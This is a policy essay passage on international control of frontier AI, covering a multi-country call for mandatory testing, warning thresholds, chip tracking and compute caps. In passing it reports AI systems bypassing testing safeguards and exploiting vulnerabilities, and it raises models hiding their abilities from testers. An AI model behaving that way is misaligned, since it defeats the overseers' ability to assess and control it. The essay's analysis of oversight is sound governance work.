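Finland and Norway have promoted a wider arrangement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, cites AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed the call, including Canada, South Africa and several EU members, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

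If the body convened its members whenever a model crossed a threshold, it could shorten the delay between one government learning of a danger and the rest finding out. The AI Office's wait for access to Mythos Preview shows how long this delay can be.

A meeting can also slow the response if governments wait for it before acting. If it adds one month to the six in the earlier example, and the doubling time is 4.7 months, the alarm would have to move from 41% of the danger level to about 36%. Members could avoid this delay by agreeing on their response in advance, or by letting each government act alone without waiting for the meeting.

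The larger objection is that the countries with the most to learn have little power over developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. A body without the United States and China could share tests and warnings, but it couldn't make those companies stop a training run. It would also need someone to give the first warning. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations like AISI, which could provide expertise, but that expertise wouldn't give the body access to developers' internal models.

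*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and some of the biggest AI companies pledged to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to pass on warnings when something serious goes wrong. Amodei's essay also welcomes White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. Barnett proposes that the United States and China exchange updates on their internal capabilities and the locations of their large data centres, which could show each side that the other is nearing a threshold.

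Warnings still help if a state stays outside the agreement. Members could strengthen their computer networks or prepare for an outbreak even if they couldn't intervene in the project that worried them. A joint restriction would be less effective, because the outside state could continue development and perhaps attract developers who wanted to avoid the restriction.

### Acting without waiting for detection

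Barnett doubts that any alarm will be reliable enough, because governments may only recognise a threshold after passing it. Governments should therefore build the means of restraint now, so that they can stop development quickly if they later decide to.

Barnett's preparations focus on chips. Governments would track existing stocks and require new chips to work only if their location can be verified. Small customers would rent computing over the internet instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. Export controls would keep the number of chip factories small, and government funding would improve the technology for checking what chips are doing.

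These preparations shorten the response time. A regulator who already knows where the chips are and has legal authority over them could act on a warning in days, while one starting from nothing might need years. Barnett ranks the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. Better training methods and dangerous models are almost impossible to take back once they exist, so Barnett wants governments to act early despite incomplete evidence.

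The second part of the plan could address much of the danger without requiring regulators to detect dangerous capabilities. States would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing and restrict research that made it possible to train stronger models below that limit. People could keep using existing AI systems. Officials would enforce the limit by checking hardware before and during training, so nobody would have to measure what the finished model could do, and a model could not evade the limit by hiding its abilities from testers.

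The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which also avoids having to prove that a model is dangerous. Lifland thinks that, with current risk assessment, officials can't decide whether to block a particular model without making disputed judgments.

The main objection to limits that apply regardless of a model's capability is the harm they could cause. A limit on training stops safe models along with dangerous ones, and officials may never learn which they have stopped. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's halt could lead to many avoidable deaths, even if no model was close to being dangerous. Companies and investors would also lose money, since many data centres have been planned on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

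This objection is strong against an immediate ban but much weaker against the preparations, which Barnett expects to cost relatively little and which don't stop anyone from training a model. The preparations do have drawbacks, such as giving governments more power to watch what people do with computers. But a ban will also become more disruptive the longer governments wait, because businesses, armies and ordinary people will come to depend on AI. A government unsure about the danger could therefore reasonably start tracking chips now and decide about a limit later.

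Regulators still need some understanding of capabilities to set a compute limit, because if the limit is too high, someone can legally train a dangerous model. Even a good limit becomes too high as training methods improve, and Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would require restrictions on research.

Barnett's preparations would be useful even if only one country made them, since it could then restrain its own developers quickly. But Barnett argues that the ban has to be global, because a dangerous system threatens everyone wherever it is built, and states won't hold back for long unless they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, so cooperating governments could cut off the supply of new chips to a state that refused to join, though it could keep training with the ones it already had.
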